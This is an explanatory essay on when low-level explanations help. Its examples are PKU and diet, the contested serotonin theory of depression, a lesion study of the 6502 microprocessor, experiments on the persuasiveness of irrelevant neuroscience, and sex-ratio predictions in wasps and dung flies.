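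The diet has limits too. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* covers eleven studies of treated children. The average IQs in these studies ranged from 94 to 104, and eight were below the standard average of 100. This shortfall is small compared with the loss the diet prevents. Starting the diet late helps much less. According to *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria*, the best chance of recovering lost IQ is in the first four to six years of life. Some adults who begin the diet become calmer and move more easily, but others don't benefit. A blood test shows an adult's current phenylalanine level, but not how phenylalanine affected her brain in early childhood.

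Phenylalanine is the right level of description for preventing this disability because doctors can control how much of it a patient has, and doing so changes the outcome. Many different faults in the gene lead to the same excess, so a dietitian can plan the meals without knowing which fault a child has. Good teaching couldn't replace the diet, and knowing the physics of the phenylalanine molecule wouldn't improve it. Other levels are better for other questions about the same patients. Some patients take a drug called BH4, which helps their remaining enzyme work, and whether it will help depends on the particular fault. If a fifteen-year-old's phenylalanine suddenly rises, she may have strayed from the diet because she is tired of eating differently from her friends.

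### The serotonin theory of depression

Nerve cells send signals by releasing serotonin into the synapse, a narrow gap between cells, where it acts on receptors on the next cell. A protein called the serotonin transporter then takes it back up. The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), block the transporter, so serotonin stays in the gap longer.

The idea that depressed people lack serotonin came from observing the effects of drugs. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* traces it to the 1950s, when some patients seemed to become depressed after taking reserpine, which depletes serotonin and related chemicals, and others recovered on drugs with the opposite effect. The National Elf Service, a digest of mental-health research, points out that researchers have since challenged the reserpine evidence. The British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed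 the serotonin theory in 1967. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning (2023), in *Fifty years on*, note that he also discussed noradrenaline, the hormone cortisol and the body's salts. Companies that sold SSRIs popularized the serotonin part in the 1990s.

A drug that raises serotonin could relieve depression even if low serotonin didn't cause it, just as a plaster cast helps a broken leg heal even though the lack of a cast didn't cause the break. The serotonin theory needs evidence that depressed people have less serotonin, or less serotonin activity, and that this shortage causes their depression.

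*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review, which is mainly a review of existing reviews. It looked for that evidence in 17 studies from six areas of research.

| Evidence | Result that would have supported the theory | What the reviewers found | Their rating of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin in blood, and its breakdown product in spinal fluid | Lower levels in depressed people | No link with depression; lower blood levels in women on antidepressants | Moderate |
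| 5-HT1A receptors, which can restrain the release of serotonin | More receptor activity in depressed people | No difference, or fewer receptors | Very low |
| The serotonin transporter | More of it in depressed people | Less of it in some brain areas | Very low |
| Cutting the supply of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin | A fall in mood | No effect in most healthy volunteers; a small fall in 75 people with a family history of depression | Very low |
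| A variant of the transporter gene | A link with depression | No link in a study of up to 115,257 people | High |
| The same variant combined with stress | A greater risk under stress | No such effect in the two largest studies | High |

They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression or even accompanies it.

The genetic results are the most reliable but the least relevant to a serotonin shortage. The variant studied makes cells produce less serotonin transporter, which, as Moncrieff and colleagues remark, should leave more serotonin in the synapse. Finding a link between the variant and depression would not have shown whether depressed people lack serotonin, and neither does finding none. The blood results are also indirect, because only about 2 per cent of the body's serotonin is in the brain. *Neurobiological mechanisms and brain network dysfunction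 in major depressive disorder*, a 2026 review, warns against using serotonin levels in the blood to measure those in the brain.

### What the critics said

*A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023), a reply signed by 35 researchers, objected that the review mixed different kinds of study and used a rating scheme that the reviewers had added after registering their plan. It also objected that the reviewers considered whether antidepressants had distorted the positive results but not the negative ones. This last objection is fair in principle, since a drug can hide a difference as easily as create one. It matters less for one of the spinal-fluid analyses, in which every patient had stopped taking medication, though some only days before.

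Jauhar and colleagues also disputed the interpretation of the brain scans. The reviewers had read lower levels of the serotonin transporter as a possible sign of more serotonin, because less serotonin would return to the cells. Jauhar and colleagues answered that lower levels could also mean there are fewer serotonin-producing nerve cells. Similarly, most 5-HT1A receptors are on the cells that receive serotonin, so having fewer of them could mean a weaker signal. If they are right, the scans are too ambiguous to count for or against the serotonin theory.

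The dispute over tryptophan is more informative because researchers changed the supposed cause, much as the PKU diet does. *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* describes how people fast overnight and then drink a mixture of amino acids that contains no tryptophan. These amino acids compete with the body's remaining tryptophan for transport into the brain, so the brain makes much less serotonin for some hours, perhaps as much as 90 per cent less. Moncrieff and her co-authors doubt that the method works reliably and note that the drink may affect the brain in other ways.

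The drink had a large effect on people who had recovered from depression and were not taking antidepressants. Their mood fell by 1.9 standard deviations more than after a dummy drink (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 3.02). Removing one possible outlier reduced the figure to 1.06. The review's table of results includes the 1.9 figure, although Jauhar and colleagues accused the reviewers of leaving this finding out. However, the review's text misleadingly describes the effect in people with a diagnosis of depression as slight. A trial with 20 recovered patients provides further evidence of an effect, because a full dose of the drink temporarily brought symptoms back and half a dose mostly didn't.

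In a blog post quoted in *Clinical Relevance*, Moncrieff replied that the drink doesn't make people depressed if they have no depression to begin with, and called this "the real test" of the theory. The claim that low serotonin is enough to make anyone depressed does fail that test, but a cause may affect only people who are already susceptible. Pollen gives only some people hay fever, and we wouldn't investigate whether it causes hay fever by studying only people who have never had it. The trials with recovered patients are good evidence that serotonin affects mood in some people, but they don't show that a shortage caused those patients' illness.

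Later work hasn't shown the simple theory to be right. *Brain serotonin release is reduced in patients with depression* (2023) reports a scanning study in which 17 depressed patients and 20 healthy people took amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin. The researchers used a radioactive tracer that serotonin pushes off receptors, so a larger fall in the tracer's binding indicates a larger release. Binding fell by an average of 15 per cent in the healthy group and 6.5 per cent in the patients. The method is more direct than a blood test, and the result suggests that depressed people release less serotonin. But individuals within each group varied by more than the difference between the two averages, the result only just reached statistical significance, and five of the patients also had Parkinson's disease.

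*Dietary Tryptophan Allocation in Depression*, another review from 2026, finds no single serotonin abnormality that depressed people share. Philip Cowen, one of the 35 researchers who signed the reply, also concedes that serotonin probably plays a role in depression but is "not the main factor" (quoted in Hlavinka, 2026, *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought*).

### Three questions in one argument

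The public argument combined three questions. Moncrieff and her co-authors investigated one of them, whether a shortage of serotonin causes depression. The shortage theory has failed as a general explanation of depression, but the tryptophan trials make it likely that serotonin contributes to some people's depression.

Some of the confusion came from treating these as a single claim. Psychiatric Times' *The Serotonin Fixation* compared the review to a refutation of the medieval belief that black bile causes depression, as if nobody took the theory seriously any more. Yet 35 researchers signed a paper defending serotonin's role. The two responses are compatible if the first is about a simple shortage and the second about serotonin as one cause among several. The comparison with black bile is still unfair, because surveys suggest that at least 80 per cent of the public think it is established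 that a "chemical imbalance" causes depression.

Whether antidepressants work is a separate question, which researchers answer by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo and comparing how they do. This requires no theory of what causes depression. The review contained no evidence about how well antidepressants work, and Carmine Pariante complained in King's College London's *A response to the serotonin theory of depression* that it cast doubt on them anyway. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The serotonin theory of depression* reported concern that patients might stop their treatment because of the news coverage.

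Moncrieff (2023), in *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, argues that the cause still matters to patients. If nobody has shown that the drugs correct a fault in the brain, she says, patients should know that, because they might then decide differently about taking them. This is a good argument for telling patients what doctors do and don't know. But her suggestion that the drugs may work through an amplified placebo effect needs support from drug trials, and the failure of the serotonin theory doesn't provide it.

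The third question is whether mood depends on chemistry at all, and it was never in doubt that it does. Grief at the news of a death involves changes in brain chemistry, whether or not serotonin is important among them. Proof that low serotonin caused every case of depression wouldn't have made mood any more chemical than it already was. Moncrieff and colleagues blur this when they write that research on serotonin has not produced convincing evidence of a biochemical basis for depression. They may mean only that no one has found a characteristic chemical abnormality in depressed people, which would be a fair summary of their results. But a reader could easily take them to mean that depression doesn't depend on the body's chemistry, and a search for abnormal levels of one chemical can't show that.

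### Complete data about a computer chip

Poor measurements explain part of the trouble with serotonin. Researchers can't track it directly throughout a living brain, so they rely on blood, spinal fluid and scans that can be interpreted in more than one way. Even a complete record of every molecule might not have settled the matter.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, examined a system for which complete data exist. The MOS 6502 is a processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, at every moment. Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, such as by adding two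 numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording could therefore apply the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip and check the results against how it is known to work.

Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to the chip by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it to stay on. They then tried to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them, and 186 for just one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

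None of the chip's transistors is specific to Donkey Kong, though someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some were. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, so a game fails to start without it if the game's opening instructions need that operation. The chip is the same whichever game it runs. The program in memory determines whether it runs Donkey Kong or Pitfall, just as Socrates' reasons, rather than his sinews, kept him in Athens. Testing other games would probably produce a different list of "special" transistors.

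Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five shown in the paper had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence which others correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but they didn't reveal how the chip carries out an instruction.

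The simulation already predicted everything the chip would do, and the data included all the circuits, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The methods didn't provide a way to group transistors into gates, gates into adders, and adders into the unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. They also suggest controlling exactly which instructions the chip carries out. If it did nothing but add, disabling a transistor would show whether addition depends on it, not just whether a game starts.

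Brains are not much like this chip. Neurons are noisy, many work in parallel, and they have far more connections than transistors do. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. A general-purpose processor may be an unusually bad subject for studies of damage, because it runs whatever program it receives. Damage to certain areas on the left side of the human brain often impairs speech whatever the person is talking about, so it reveals more than chip damage that stops one video game from running. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" accepts that we should be cautious in applying its results to brains, but argues that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand and sees little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains.

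That reply doesn't show that the methods fail on brains. Jonas and Kording call their own use of them naive, and neuroscientists usually design tasks to isolate one ability, which the three video games in the experiment don't do. Better methods also exist, including newer ways of finding patterns in the activity of many cells at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest trying them on chips first. Their experiment does show that a method can produce orderly, brain-like results without revealing how the system works, so such results alone can't show that a researcher has understood a brain.

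### Explaining a failure and explaining how something works

The people who made PKU treatable didn't know how a brain produces intelligence, but they only needed to know what was preventing it from developing. Likewise, an engineer could keep the chip running by protecting the 1,560 transistors that every game needs, without knowing what an adder is. A single part or chemical can often explain why a system failed, but it seldom explains how the system works when nothing is wrong. The success with PKU therefore doesn't suggest that amino acids could explain how a healthy child learns to multiply.

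Depression, like PKU, is something going wrong, but the evidence that one chemical explains it is weaker. Most children with untreated PKU become disabled, and early treatment prevents this in almost all of them. In contrast, most healthy people stay well when researchers lower their serotonin, and Hlavinka reports that at least 30 per cent of people with depression don't respond to SSRIs.

Doctors identify PKU by a chemical in the blood, but they diagnose depression from how a person feels and behaves, which may have unrelated causes in different people. Intellectual disability is a similarly broad category. Phenylalanine explains very little of it overall, because most people with an intellectual disability don't have PKU, but it explains nearly all of the disability in those who do. Depression may also include a group for whom serotonin matters a great deal, and a study that averaged over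 everyone with the diagnosis could easily miss them. Nobody has yet found a test that identifies them.

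## Why low-level explanations persuade even when they add nothing

Advertising explains some of the public's confidence that a chemical imbalance causes depression. People may also be confident because they find an explanation more satisfying when it mentions the brain or some other lower-level detail, even if the detail explains nothing. Psychologists have investigated this possibility.

### A sentence about the brain

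In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether neuroscience makes an explanation more persuasive even when it adds nothing. They described 18 findings from psychology and asked people to rate explanations of them from −3 to 3. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 per cent of people know this, when only 50 per cent do.

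The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the result. In some versions, the researchers added that brain scans linked this "curse of knowledge" to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. The scans might show where in the brain something happens, but they don't explain why people overestimate what others know.

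*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original experiment, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, which had an average rating of 0.88, compared with −0.28 for the bad ones. Adding a sentence about the brain raised the ratings of bad explanations among both novices and students, so taking the class didn't prevent the effect. Experts didn't rate bad explanations higher when they included the sentence, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

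Adding low-level detail makes an explanation longer, and people may simply like long explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. In the same series of studies, jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than the plain words "brain scans". Pictures of brains don't seem to be responsible either. Michael et al. (2013) combined ten experiments of their own with data from an earlier one, which had suggested that brain images made readers trust an article's reasoning. They found that an image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with the article.

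### Lizards and testosterone

If neither jargon nor pictures explain the effect, it might come from something special about the brain, or from a general liking for explanations that refer to a more basic science. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tried to separate these possibilities in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They arranged six sciences in a hierarchy, with social science at the top, then psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. For four findings from each science, they wrote good and bad explanations, then made a second version of each that mentioned the science one level down. For physics, which has no science below it, they mentioned smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

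One of the biological findings was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male, even with no female around. The good explanation was that males defend their territory in the mating season and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are looking for mates, and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The lower-level version of each added that aggressive behaviour is associated with high levels of testosterone and similar hormones. Experts in each field confirmed that the added material explained nothing more, and the versions differed in length by at most four words.

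The final sample was 259 people, 147 of them recruited online and 112 undergraduates. Each person rated twelve explanations, which either all included the lower-level material or all omitted it.

| Explanations | Average rating (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Good | 1.76 |
| Bad | 0.53 |
| With lower-level material | 1.26 |
| Without it | 1.04 |

The lower-level material raised ratings by 0.22 points, while the difference between a real explanation and an empty one was 1.23 points. Among the people recruited online, the material raised the ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but those of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80.

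Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people generally prefer reductive explanations, but their results for the separate sciences are less convincing. The effect was statistically significant only in psychology. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. In social science, explanations were rated lower with the psychological material (0.90) than without it (1.13).

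Prestige might explain why neuroscience impresses people, since the same participants gave it the highest combined score for rigour, difficulty and prestige, above even physics. But prestige doesn't explain the whole pattern, because participants also thought more highly of psychology than of social science, yet adding psychology to a social science explanation didn't help. Perhaps people value a lower level only when it sounds like a physical mechanism. That would fit all six results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this idea.

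### Repeating the experiments

Väth and colleagues began with a classroom demonstration that Julia Fischer, one of the team, had been running since 2008 for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Among the 887 students who took part, the brain sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. However, this was only one of the 18 findings, and the results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

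The team then ran a preregistered online study with all 18 findings. They aimed for 1,000 participants but got usable data from 430, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The brain sentence raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no clear sign that bad explanations benefited more than good ones. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so the choice of examples can matter a lot.

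Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople. It did more to make them feel that they understood something than to change their minds about it. It raised their ratings of how good or satisfying an explanation was, or how well they felt they understood it, by about 0.28 standard deviations, but raised their agreement with a conclusion by only 0.09. In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), irrelevant neuroscience made readers much more confident that they understood a study but no better at finding the flaw in it.

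The broader claim about all the sciences has replicated less well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than previously thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records an earlier failure in a student project, which is less informative because the project also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations. That difference was large in the original study, so the project may not have been sensitive enough to detect a much smaller effect.

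Expertise seems to weaken the effect, though perhaps only within a person's own subject. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in the six sciences or philosophy for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). Scientists still showed the effect when they judged explanations from other fields.

### What patients infer from a chemical cause

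Overrating an explanation of an illness can do more harm than overrating one of lizards, because a patient may use it to decide what to do. Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014), in *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*, recruited people who reported a past or current episode of depression and gave them a fake biological test, which was a cheek swab according to PsyPost's *Blame it on biology*. They told half the participants that the test had revealed a serotonin deficiency and the other half that their serotonin was normal.

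In this experiment, the people who believed they had a chemical imbalance blamed themselves no less than the others did, although the chemical explanation is often defended as a way to relieve patients of guilt. They were also more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their moods, and they thought medication more credible and effective than psychotherapy. Some of the difference may have arisen because the other group was reassured to hear that their brain chemistry was normal.

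Preferring medication was a fairly natural response to the fake result, since someone who has just been told that she is short of serotonin has a reason to want a drug that raises it. But nothing in the result showed that psychotherapy would fail, and the pessimism had even less basis. People who conclude that depression will be hard to escape because it is chemical are assuming that chemical problems are especially hard to change. PKU has a chemical cause, yet doctors can prevent most of the damage with a diet.

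PsyPost's *Reimagining depression as an alarm bell rather than a broken brain* describes an experiment in which 279 participants read about a woman called Alex whose blood test showed low serotonin. Some read that this meant her brain was malfunctioning. Others read that serotonin is supposed to fall when a person's needs are not being met, so her low level signaled a problem in her life. The second group thought that Alex's depression was less severe and that she had more control over it. Both groups read the same chemical fact, so the difference came from the interpretation the researchers attached to it. Neither interpretation is an established account of what serotonin does.

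Chemical and genetic explanations also affect how people see others with mental illness. Stigma researchers writing for PsyPost report that people who attribute mental illness to brain disease or heredity tend to blame those affected less, but are also more pessimistic about their recovery, more willing to exclude them and more likely to think them dangerous. These attitudes may have a common source, since people who think that someone's brain makes her act as she does may excuse what she has done and still expect her to do it again.

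It is harder to tell whether the chemical explanation changes what patients do over the years. Dolan (2026), in *How believing in a chemical imbalance keeps patients on antidepressants longer*, reports that people who attribute their depression or anxiety to an imbalance take antidepressants for much longer than those who see it as a reaction to events, and less often try to stop, even when their symptoms are mild. This doesn't establish the causal claim in the title. The belief could make people stay on the drugs, but people who have taken a drug for years may also come to believe in the imbalance because it makes sense of the treatment, or because their doctors keep mentioning it.

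### Highbrow misinformation

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Highbrow climate misinformation*, used the term "highbrow misinformation" for a kind of claim that misleads educated people. He spent much of his time at academic events correcting other professors' mistaken beliefs about climate change. Often the source of the mistake contained an accurate statement, but it was deep in the text and framed so that most readers would misunderstand it. The journalist Kelsey Piper applied the term to claims about language models in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*.

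One of Heath's examples is the claim that 100 companies are responsible for 71 per cent of global emissions. The figure comes from a database of fossil fuel producers, many of which are states or state-owned enterprises. Investor-owned corporations account for less than half of those emissions, but readers who see "companies" think of private business. Some then call for nationalising the fossil fuel industry, which Heath thinks would probably slow the move to clean energy.

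Another example is a study's claim that climate change will reduce world output by 19 per cent by 2050. This sounds as if people will be poorer than they are now, but the figure compares output in 2050 with what it would have been without further warming. Heath expects output to double by then even with this loss. He mistakenly says that it would otherwise have grown by 119 per cent. If a doubled economy is 19 per cent smaller than it would have been, it would otherwise have grown by about 147 per cent (2 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.47).

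Heath's idea fits some of the psychological findings better than others. It fits the story about Alex fairly well, since people formed different beliefs about her prospects depending on how her blood result was framed. It doesn't fit the fake swab test, because the researchers told participants something untrue. It also doesn't fit the lizard experiment well, because a reader who likes the sentence about testosterone overrates the explanation but doesn't come to believe anything false about lizards.

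The word "highbrow" can still fit the experiments, even though irrelevant neuroscience impresses experts less than novices. Heath's professors were mostly not specialists in the economics of climate change, and trained scientists are susceptible outside their own fields too. Heath's examples of misleading reports and his memories of conversations show that the mistake occurs, but not how common it is. To find that out, someone would have to show people the headlines and ask what they had concluded.

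### Deleting the low-level phrase

You can check whether a low-level phrase adds anything to an explanation by deciding which question the explanation should answer, then deleting only that phrase and seeing whether you would predict anything differently. Those predictions should include what would happen if someone changed the low-level thing itself.

We learn no more from "meditation makes people calmer by changing their brains" than from "meditation makes people calmer", because anything that makes people calmer changes their brains in some way. Hopkins, quoted by Language Log, makes this point about the many headlines announcing that meditation or marriage "literally changes your brain". One commenter there offered a more charitable reading, that researchers have measured a particular change. That would be worth knowing, because if we were told that eight weeks of meditation thickened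 a certain part of the brain, we could also predict what a scan would show.

Whether the sentence about testosterone adds anything depends on the question. Without it, the good explanation still leads us to expect a male lizard to bob his head at a rival, so the sentence adds nothing to the answer. It might matter to someone who wanted to stop the bobbing, since it suggests interfering with the hormone. But we learn from it only that aggression and testosterone go together, and to predict that less testosterone would mean less bobbing, we would need to know that the hormone causes the aggression. Deleting the sentence from the bad explanation also makes it easier to see that all that remains is the claim that lizards bob their heads in the mating season because head-bobbing is common then.

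The explanation "This child is at risk because phenylalanine is building up in her blood" is useful because, without the mention of phenylalanine, we would have no reason to expect a special diet to protect her. "Your depression comes from a chemical imbalance" is much less useful to a patient who wants to know whether she will recover or whether psychotherapy would help. It doesn't specify which chemical is involved or how hard the imbalance is to correct, so it gives her no basis for predicting either.

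A phrase can pass this check and still be false. "Low serotonin is enough to make anyone depressed" passes because it makes a prediction about healthy volunteers, but the tryptophan experiments contradicted that prediction.

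## Testing "built to reproduce" against animal and human behaviour

People sometimes explain ambition, jealousy or buying an expensive car by saying that human beings are built to reproduce. The phrase can express three claims. The objective claim is that natural selection favoured inherited differences that led our ancestors to leave more offspring. The as-if claim is that a person now acts as though she were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The claim about aims is that she really is trying to, as someone running along a platform is trying to catch a train.

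The objective claim is true of every living species, but neither of the other claims follows from it. A reed warbler descends from birds that reproduced successfully by feeding whatever begged in their nests. If a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest, the cuckoo chick throws out the warbler's own eggs, and the warbler feeds the chick for weeks. Selection for reproduction produced this behaviour, but a warbler that acted as if to maximise its descendants would abandon the nest.

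The as-if claim can also hold for organisms that have no aims, such as plants. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, note that plants often vary their fertility by a factor of thousands in response to rainfall and other conditions. People can also want a large family and not have one. The same paper proposes that many people who delay having children for their education end up with fewer than they wanted.

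To test the claim that an organism behaves as if it were built to reproduce, we can work out which behaviour would leave the most descendants and compare it with what the organism does. Some of the most successful tests of the claim have been on insects.

### Why some wasps have few sons

In most species, selection keeps the numbers of males and females about equal. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, until males are no longer scarce. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that this argument assumes sons compete with males from the whole population. If brothers compete mainly with each other for the same few females, a mother gains little from extra sons.

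The small wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* comes close to this situation. A female lays her eggs on the pupa of a large fly, sometimes more than 50 on one host. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males emerge first, cannot fly, and stay to compete for the females as they emerge. The females typically mate once and then leave to find new hosts.

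Suppose that n mothers share a host, that each lays the same number of eggs, and that their offspring mate only with each other. One mother makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, while each of the others makes a fraction s. She gets grandchildren through her daughters and through her sons' matings. With one mother's clutch as the unit, her success is

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

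The first term is the number of her daughters. The next is her sons' share of all the males, which we multiply by the number of females available to them. If s is the fraction on which selection settles, no mother can do better by departing from it, so the slope of W with respect to x must be zero when x equals s:

−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − s)/(ns) = 0

Solving this gives s = (n − 1)/2n. Two mothers should each produce 25 per cent sons and four mothers 37.5 per cent, and the figure approaches 50 per cent as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

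We can check the result by counting a mother's daughters and the females her sons mate with. Suppose two mothers lay 20 eggs each, and the first has 5 sons and 15 daughters. If the second does the same, she has 15 daughters and her sons mate with half of the 30 females, for a total of 30. If she has 10 sons instead, she has 10 daughters and her sons mate with two-thirds of the 25 females, for a total of 26.7. With only 2 sons, her total is 27.4.

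Hamilton's fraction must be corrected for wasps because their daughters develop from fertilised eggs and their sons from unfertilised ones. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that when brothers mate with sisters, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. Selection therefore favours still more daughters, and the corrected fraction is (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

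| Mothers sharing a host | Predicted share of sons, simple formula | With the correction for wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as possible | as few as possible |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

### What the wasps do

A lone *Nasonia* female typically produces only about 10 to 15 per cent sons. The share rises as more mothers use the same host, roughly as the formula predicts. In 1980 the biologist John Werren tested a less obvious prediction, about a mother who lays on a host that another has already used. Suppose the first mother left 3 sons and 30 daughters, and the second has room for only 3 eggs. Three daughters would give her 3 mated females, while three sons would be half of the six males and could expect about 15 matings between them. Werren found that latecomers that added few eggs laid mostly sons and those that added many laid mostly daughters,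 though individual wasps varied a good deal.

The as-if claim is at its best here because it predicts that a latecomer's sex ratio will depend on the size of her clutch, which nobody would have expected from knowing only that *Nasonia* lays eggs on flies. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that researchers have found mothers adjusting their sex ratios in this general way in organisms from malaria parasites to fig wasps.

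Fig wasps also fit the prediction, though less exactly. A mother crawls into a fig, lays her eggs in its flowers and usually dies there. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. The share of sons rises with the number of mothers in the fig, but it is often lower than predicted.

Some wasps depart much further from the theory. *Sclerodermus* mothers produce almost only daughters even when several of them share a host, although the theory predicts a smaller bias in that case. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, show mathematically that cooperation between related females could favour extra daughters. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, argue that cooperation has explained the direction of the bias in *Sclerodermus*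 but not its size. Because a few dominant mothers seem to produce most of the sons in a group, they model what would happen if those mothers suppressed the others' sons.

Nobody can derive a prediction from the claim that an animal maximises its descendants until they specify the choices open to the animal and what each would bring, so a failed prediction usually counts against those details first. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, had to extend the theory before they could derive any numerical prediction from it about wasps that lay differently beside sisters than beside strangers. Biologists can respond to a failed prediction by adding an assumption that makes the animal a maximiser after all. That is suspect when nobody can check the assumption, but researchers can find out whether a few *Sclerodermus* mothers produce most of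 the sons, and if they don't, the explanation fails.

In some fig wasps, a mother lays most of her sons first and her daughters afterwards. Suppose a mother lays 10 sons and then, if she has room, 90 daughters. Alone in a fig, she produces 10 per cent sons. If other mothers have filled so many flowers that she can lay only 40 eggs, she produces 10 sons and 30 daughters, or 25 per cent sons, without detecting the other mothers. The change in sex ratio therefore gives us no reason to think that she counts her rivals or wants grandchildren.

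The rule and the formula give the same proportion of sons in a crowded fig but can differ in other conditions. If an experimenter blocked most of the flowers in an otherwise empty fig, a mother who followed the rule would still lay 25 per cent sons, though fewer sons would give her more grandchildren. The two also differ in *Nasonia* when females run out of sperm. *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) found too many sons among the offspring of females short of sperm, who cannot fertilise enough eggs to produce the usual number of daughters.

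### How long a dung fly mates

Male yellow dung flies wait around fresh cowpats for females that come to lay eggs. In the 1970s the biologist Geoff Parker asked how long a male should spend mating with each female. A female has usually mated before, and the longer the new male mates with her, the more of her eggs he fertilises in place of earlier males. Parker measured this by sterilising some males with radiation, so that the eggs they fertilised didn't hatch. Each additional minute of mating gained a male fewer fertilised eggs than the minute before.

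Time spent with one female is time not spent looking for another. Searching for a female and guarding her while she lays took about 156 minutes on average. The best mating time is therefore the one that maximises

eggs fertilised / (156 + minutes spent mating)

Parker calculated that a male fly should stop mating after about 41 minutes. The flies stopped after about 36, by which time they had fertilised roughly 80 per cent of the eggs.

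A male that stayed longer would fertilise more of this female's eggs but fewer eggs per hour. If he fertilises 80 per cent of a clutch in 192 minutes, including the search and the guarding, he averages 0.25 of a clutch per hour. If he mated for 100 minutes, the total time would be 256 minutes, and he would average only 0.23 of a clutch per hour even if he fertilised all the eggs.

A prediction accurate to within five minutes is impressive, since "as long as possible" would have been a natural guess. But Parker could make it only after measuring the diminishing returns and the search time. Someone who knew only that selection had shaped dung flies to leave offspring could not have predicted 41 minutes. The prediction also doesn't explain what makes a male stop, which could be the amount of sperm he has transferred or how long he has been mating.

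### Do small families leave more grandchildren?

People in rich countries now have few children, although they could feed many more than their ancestors could. This seems to be strong but not conclusive evidence against the as-if claim. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an animal breeding as fast as it could would not leave the most descendants, because breeding wears out the mother and the young compete for what their parents can provide. A small family might therefore produce more grandchildren than a large one.

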